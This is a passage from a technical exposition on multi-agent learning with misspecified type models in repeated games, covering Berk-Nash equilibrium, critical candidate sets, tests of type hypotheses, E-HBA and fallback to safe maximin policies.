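Suppose a partner cooperates with probability 0.75 in every round. The agent considers two types, equally likely at first, that cooperate with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5. If the partner cooperates in 150 of 200 rounds, the odds in favour of the 0.9 type are

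$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.5}\right)^{150}\left(\frac{0.1}{0.5}\right)^{50} \approx 2{,}200.$$

The agent is now more than 99.9% sure of the 0.9 type, whose forecast is 15 percentage points too high. Which type the agent settles on also depends heavily on luck. With four fewer cooperations, the odds would have been about 3 to 1 in favour of the 0.5 type. Over many such matches, the agent ends up more than 99% sure of the 0.9 type about 60% of the time and of the 0.5 type about 18% of the time.

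Relative entropy, the measure of forecasting error introduced earlier, determines which type has the most probability in the long run. It is about 0.092 nats per round for the 0.9 type and 0.131 for the 0.5 type, measured against the partner's true probabilities. The logarithm of the odds in favour of the 0.9 type grows on average by the difference, 0.0385 per round, so the odds are about 2,200 to 1 after 200 rounds. R. H. Berk showed in 1966 that with independent data of this kind, the belief eventually concentrates on the types with the smallest relative entropy.

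The type with the smallest relative entropy may not be the one whose probability of cooperation is closest to the partner's. If the partner cooperated 72% of the time, the 0.9 type would be off by 18 points and the 0.5 type by 22, but the belief would settle on the 0.5 type. Relative entropy heavily penalises giving a low probability to something that happens often, and the 0.9 type gives defection a probability of only 0.1. If two types tie, the belief may never settle, as in the earlier example of the partner who tosses a fair coin.

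### When the agent's actions determine the evidence

Berk's result assumes that the data don't depend on what the learner does, but a planning agent's actions affect what it sees. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, extend the theory to this case. They weight each type's relative entropy by how often the agent takes each action, so a type can fit well by correctly predicting only what follows the actions the agent takes most. A Berk-Nash equilibrium is a strategy that is optimal under some belief over only the types that fit best when the agent follows that strategy. Using small random changes to the payoffs, they prove that if agents who care only about the current round settle into stable behaviour, that behaviour is a Berk-Nash equilibrium.

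Behaviour may not settle, though. In one of their examples, a seller chooses between two prices without knowing how customers respond. The example allows a range of demand curves, but two of them are enough to show the problem:

| | Average sales at price 2 | Average sales at price 10 | Better price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 34 | 2 | 2 |
| First candidate | 34 | 10 | 10 |
| Second candidate | 30 | 2 | 2 |

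When the seller charges 10, sales match the second candidate's predictions, under which the best price is 2. When the seller charges 2, sales match the first candidate's predictions, under which the best price is 10. If sales are normally distributed with variance 1, a round at price 10 gives on average 32 nats of evidence for the second candidate, and a round at price 2 gives 8 nats for the first. The seller therefore charges 2 in about four rounds out of five. It earns 58.4 per round on average, but could earn 68 by always charging 2.

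The seller's belief keeps changing, but the share of rounds at each price settles down. *Dynamics and Contracts for an Agent with Misspecified Beliefs* (2024) proves more generally that, under mild conditions, the action frequencies of a short-sighted learner with two actions converge with probability 1 to a Berk-Nash equilibrium.

If a type gives some outcome probability zero, a single chance event can permanently determine what the agent believes and does. In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, action A succeeds a quarter of the time and action B three quarters of the time. The first candidate type has the correct success rate for B but gives A no chance of success. The second has the correct rate for A but gives B only a one-quarter chance. The payoffs make A the best action under the first candidate and B the best under the second. A single success with A rules out the first candidate,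 and the agent then plays B forever. The agent is now certain of the second candidate, whose success rate for B is 50 percentage points too low, although the first would have given the correct rate in every remaining round.

These results assume that agents treat their environment as stationary and ignore their own influence on what others do later, which excludes partners such as grim trigger. *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (2015) extends the equilibrium concept to problems where actions change a state, and that state could include a record of recent moves.

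### Harmless errors and harmful ones

A wrong prediction matters only if it leads to a worse action. Albrecht and colleagues show this with a partner that alternates between two actions, L and R, starting with L. The planning agent's task is to match its partner's action once. Its candidate set contains one type that always plays R and one that repeats the sequence L, R, R. Each type is wrong about half the time, but both correctly predict R in the second round, so the agent completes the task by then whatever its prior is.

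Now suppose the only type on the list alternates in the opposite order, starting with R. The agent predicts the partner's action incorrectly in every round, so it always chooses the wrong action and never completes the task. If the type makes a random slip 5% of the time, the agent expects a 95% chance of success each round. Under this type, 20 failures in a row have a probability of about $10^{-26}$. Even after they occur, the type's posterior probability is still 1, because it is the only type on the list.

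Both examples assume that the agent discounts the future. Without discounting, it would be indifferent between finishing now and finishing later.

A list of types can also predict perfectly until the agent acts on it. Suppose the agent plays the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a discount factor of 0.9, and its prior gives probability 0.2 to "always cooperate" and 0.8 to tit-for-tat. Each type takes the wrong action 5% of the time. As in the earlier calculation, the agent defects once to test its partner and then cooperates. If the partner is actually playing grim trigger, its first retaliation convinces the agent that it faces tit-for-tat, so the agent returns to cooperating and expects its partner to do the same. Every further defection looks like a slip under both types, so the odds between them don't change and the agent keeps cooperating. It earns 5 in the first round and nothing afterwards,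 when it could have earned 30 by never defecting.

### Critical types and four guarantees

Albrecht and colleagues call a candidate set critical if it can trap the agent in this way. Formally, there must be a group of states in which the task is unfinished, with three properties:

1. After any history that ends in one of these states, some action could lead to completion, both in the agent's estimate and in reality.
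2. The agent has a positive probability of entering the group.
3. Once inside, the agent never leaves.

They then compare the planning agent with an informed agent that uses the same planning method but always knows the others' current and future types. Both receive a payoff of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. Let $p_X(t)$ be the probability that the informed agent finishes within $t$ steps, and $p_X$ the probability that it ever finishes. $p_Y(t)$ and $p_Y$ are the same probabilities for the planning agent. There are four guarantees, of which the third implies the first two and the fourth implies all the others. The first three also require that the types are not critical.

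| Guarantee | In symbols | Sufficient condition |
|---|---|---|
| If the informed agent might finish, so might the planning agent | $p_X>0 \Rightarrow p_Y>0$ | The planning agent chooses only actions that could really lead to completion |
| If the informed agent is certain to finish, so is the planning agent | $p_X=1 \Rightarrow p_Y=1$ | It enters only states that the informed agent might enter |
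| The planning agent is at least as likely to finish | $p_Y \ge p_X$ | It chooses only actions that the informed agent might choose, and neither discounts |
| It is also at least as likely to finish by any deadline | $p_Y(t) \ge p_X(t)$ for every $t$ | A probabilistic bisimulation exists |

With the alternating partner and the first candidate set, the planning agent satisfies the first three guarantees but not the fourth. The informed agent finishes in the first round, so $p_X(1) = 1$. If the planning agent gives its two types equal prior probability, it has no reason to prefer L or R at the start and guesses, so $p_Y(1) = 1/2$. Both agents are certain to finish by the second round.

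Discounting complicates the third guarantee because it makes speed valuable. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent prefers an 80% chance of finishing now, worth 0.8, to certain completion five steps later, worth 0.59. An agent may therefore rate two actions equally even though one is less likely to complete the task. In this case, the theorem guarantees only that both agents' chances of completing the task lie between the lowest and highest that the informed agent could have, depending on how it breaks ties.

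The condition for the second guarantee is not quite sufficient when the partner's behaviour depends on the history. Suppose the task is again to match the partner, who plays R with a probability that starts at 1/4 and halves each round, and otherwise plays L. The informed agent plays L and is certain to finish eventually. A planning agent whose only type usually plays R keeps choosing R. It could finish in any round, so its types are not critical, and it enters no state that the informed agent couldn't enter. But its chance of ever finishing is about 42%. The guarantee holds if the agent's chance of finishing within some fixed number of rounds never falls below a fixed positive level.

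A probabilistic bisimulation sorts states into classes that meet three conditions. Both agents start in the same class, and no class contains both finished and unfinished states. From any two states in the same class, the informed agent in one and the planning agent in the other must also have equal chances of moving to each class. The two agents are then equally likely to be in any given class after each step, so $p_X(t) = p_Y(t)$ for every $t$. They don't have to choose the same actions. For instance, if a room has two equally quick exits, a robot that takes the left one because it is mistaken about its partner can match an informed robot that takes the right one.

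Efficient algorithms exist for checking bisimulation, and Albrecht and colleagues recommend them for verifying a candidate set. But the probability of moving from one class to another depends on the partner's actual behaviour, so the check needs the true types. A designer can run it against known programs, or against a range of hypothetical partners to find out which ones the set can handle, but it can't certify the set for use with an unknown partner. The check also covers only task completion, so it doesn't apply to an infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where the agent's goal is to maximise its payoff.

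### Testing a type during play

During play, the agent can check whether a type's predictions fit the evidence in absolute terms. In the opening example, the 0.9 type predicts 180 cooperations in 200 rounds, with a standard deviation of 4.2, and the 0.5 type predicts 100, with a standard deviation of 7.1. The actual count of 150 is about seven standard deviations from both predictions, so the agent has strong evidence against each type even though its posterior is almost certain of one of them.

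A simple count is not enough when the forecasts change from round to round. The type that alternates in the wrong order gets the long-run frequencies exactly right and every individual prediction wrong. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, give a more general test. It can examine one type or the averaged forecast of the whole belief, and it works as follows:

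1. After each round, record the partner's action and the probabilities that the type gave to all its possible actions.
2. Draw an action from those same probabilities and add it to an artificial record. Do the same for $N$ further artificial records.
3. Score every record with one or more functions that measure how well its actions fit the forecasts.
4. Compare the real record with the first artificial one by averaging the difference in their scores over all rounds so far. Compare each of the $N$ other records with the first one in the same way.
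5. Fit a curve to the $N$ artificial differences. The curve is a skew-normal distribution, a bell curve that can lean to one side.
6. Divide the height of the curve at the real difference by its maximum height. Reject the type if the result is below 0.01.

Three scores have been tried for measuring how well a type fits the observed actions. The first divides the probability of the observed action by that of the type's most likely action. The second compares the observed action's probability with the probabilities of actions sampled from the type. The third measures the overlap between how often each action was observed and the average probability the type assigned to it.

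The last step only approximates a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this extreme if the type is correct. When the curve is a symmetric bell, its height falls to 1% of the maximum about three standard deviations from the centre. A correct type produces a difference that large only about 0.24% of the time, so the test rejects a correct type less often than its nominal 1% level suggests.

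In the first experiments, the partner's action probabilities were random in every round and did not depend on past actions. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy simulated 1,000 interactions of 10,000 rounds each, with 2, 10 or 20 actions. The hypothesised type was correct in half of the interactions. With suitable scores, accuracy, measured as the share of rounds in which the test was right, was often close to 100%. The frequency score alone did very badly at detecting wrong types, because all these random behaviours have the same long-run frequencies. Fifty artificial records were enough, and even ten gave an average accuracy of 90%. Each update took less than 10 milliseconds.

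The test did less well with partners that react. In the 78 two-player games used to study priors, it generally accepted correct types but had mixed success rejecting wrong ones. A wrong decision tree may differ from the true one only on branches that the agent's own moves never reach. When the agent acted at random, it explored more branches and accuracy improved considerably, especially for decision trees. Accuracy stayed fairly low for neural networks, partly because some wrong networks behaved almost exactly like the true one. Random moves can also lower the agent's payoff, since one of them is enough to set off grim trigger.

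Per-round accuracy doesn't show how often the test falsely rejects at least once during a long interaction. An agent that abandoned its types at the first rejection would have many chances to do so by mistake. Albrecht and colleagues instead suggest acting when the test persistently rejects the types.

A test of the whole belief can reject it even when the true type is on the list, because the belief's early forecasts will be wrong. The inequality $B(A) \ge w\,P^*(A)$, where $w$ is the true type's prior probability, limits how often this happens. If a test has at most a 1% chance of rejecting when the belief generates the data, it has at most a $0.01/w$ chance of rejecting when the true type generates them. With ten equally likely types, that bound is 10%.

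Given enough data, the test also rejects types whose errors are harmless, and over 10,000 rounds it can reject a type whose forecast is off by a single percentage point. Albrecht and Stone suggest that an agent needs to know whether a model is good enough for its task, and that strict correctness is probably the wrong standard. They add that a test doesn't show why a model failed or how to revise it.

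### Adding a model that learns

One remedy is to add a learning model to the candidate set as an extra type. The hand-written types let the planner adapt quickly at the start, and it can rely on the learning model if they fail. Albrecht and colleagues recommend this as a practical way to ensure that the set eventually stops being critical.

In the grim trigger example, suppose the agent gives a prior probability of 1% to a simple learner that models the partner as cooperating with a fixed but unknown probability. After five rounds, the partner has cooperated once and defected four times, and the learner's probability has risen to about 79%. From the sixth round on, the agent does better to defect, which gives it a total return of 10.9 instead of 5. This is still far below 30, because the learner could not predict the punishment before the agent provoked it.

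The learner must also be able to represent the pattern. Albrecht and colleagues say that any standard modelling method would eventually learn the alternating partner's strategy, but a frequency counter would not. After an odd number of rounds, L leads by one, so the counter predicts L when the partner is about to play R. After an even number, the counts are equal, and the agent's small remaining belief in the wrong alternating type makes R look likelier when the partner is about to play L. An agent that always picks the likelier match therefore fails in every round until rounding error reduces that belief to zero. A learner that records what the partner does after each of its own previous actions would succeed in the fourth round, given an even prior.

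### Using past payoffs

The agent can also judge its own strategies by what they have earned. Expert algorithms do this without modelling the partner. They choose among a fixed set of strategies, called experts, according to their past payoffs. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *E-HBA*, combine the two approaches by giving each expert the value

$$(1-C)\,\bar U + C\,U^*,$$

where $\bar U$ is its average past payoff, $U^*$ is the average payoff that the type-based model predicts for it, and $C$ is the agent's confidence in the model. The confidence is based on the probability of each observed action divided by the probability of the action that the type considered most likely. The program averages this ratio over types, using the posterior as weights, and then over rounds.

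The E-HBA experiments used five expert algorithms in the same 78 games, over 5,000 rounds, with five experts and five types. When the true type was on the list, E-HBA improved the expert algorithms' payoffs by up to 15%, but the ordinary type-based planner earned the most. When the true type was left out, E-HBA earned about as much as the original expert algorithms in most cases. The ordinary planner earned much less because it often played at random, which happens when the observed actions rule out every type and the product posterior becomes undefined. Some lists still helped because they contained a type similar to the missing one.

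Albrecht and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in the confidence measure, which always gives a confidence of 1 to a type that predicts every action with equal probability. For the partner that cooperates 75% of the time, the true type would score only 0.83 and the 0.9 type 0.78, while the 0.5 type would score 1. E-HBA would therefore assign the most confidence to the 0.5 type, even though it gives the least information about what the partner will do.

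More recent tests suggest that the harm depends on how much the partner differs from the listed types. Schwartz and colleagues' planner lost only part of its advantage when the other agents were retrained from new random seeds, while Zhu and Lin's belief planners did worse than simple safe agents when opponents chased them.

### Falling back on a safe policy

If the agent no longer trusts any of its types, it can switch to a maximin policy, which maximises the payoff it is guaranteed whatever the others do and requires no model of them. In the grim trigger example, the maximin policy is to defect, which guarantees at least 1 per round. An agent that switched to it after three unexpected defections would also earn 10.9.

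Switching to the maximin policy gives up any benefit from cooperation. In the penalty game, the maximin policy is to play middle, which earns 0 against a partner who always plays left, while playing left would earn 10. Switching because of a false alarm can also make the partner less cooperative. If the agent mistakes a few slips by tit-for-tat for a change of policy and starts defecting, it provokes the defections it was trying to guard against and earns 1 per round instead of 3.

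Albrecht and Stone describe several methods that compromise between a best response and a safe policy, using a parameter that sets how far the agent trusts its model. In a 2011 method by Wang and colleagues, the agent considers every model within a distance $\delta$ of the frequencies it has observed and picks the action with the best worst-case payoff across those models.

Suppose the partner in the penalty game has played left 90% of the time and right 10%, and the agent allows for an error of 10 percentage points. In the worst case, the partner plays left 80% of the time and right 20%, and playing left is still worth 8 − 4 = 4. If the agent allowed for an error of more than about 23 points, it would play middle. The designer has to choose $\delta$, and a larger value protects against larger errors but gives up more payoff when the model is right.

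This calculation limits only the loss from misjudging the current round. It doesn't cover later losses if the partner changes its behaviour in response. Against grim trigger, for example, even a rare defection sets off permanent punishment. To account for such losses, the agent would have to consider the worst case over whole policies, including ones that punish it forever, and few actions would then look safe.

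### Widening the candidate set

Most of these remedies take effect only after the types have failed to predict the partner's behaviour. Adding grim trigger to the candidate set could prevent the first defection, because the agent would account for the risk of permanent punishment before testing its partner. With the payoffs used earlier and no slips, it would not test its partner if grim trigger's probability were at least about 18%.

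Besides having the drawbacks described earlier, a wider set of policies can make the agent too cautious. For example, if the partner always cooperates, an agent that gives grim trigger a probability of 20% never learns this, and so earns 3 per round when it could earn 5.

The designer also has to think of the missing policy before it matters. In the grim trigger example, neither the posterior nor the hypothesis test could have shown in time that a policy was missing, because every type on the list predicted the partner correctly until the agent defected.
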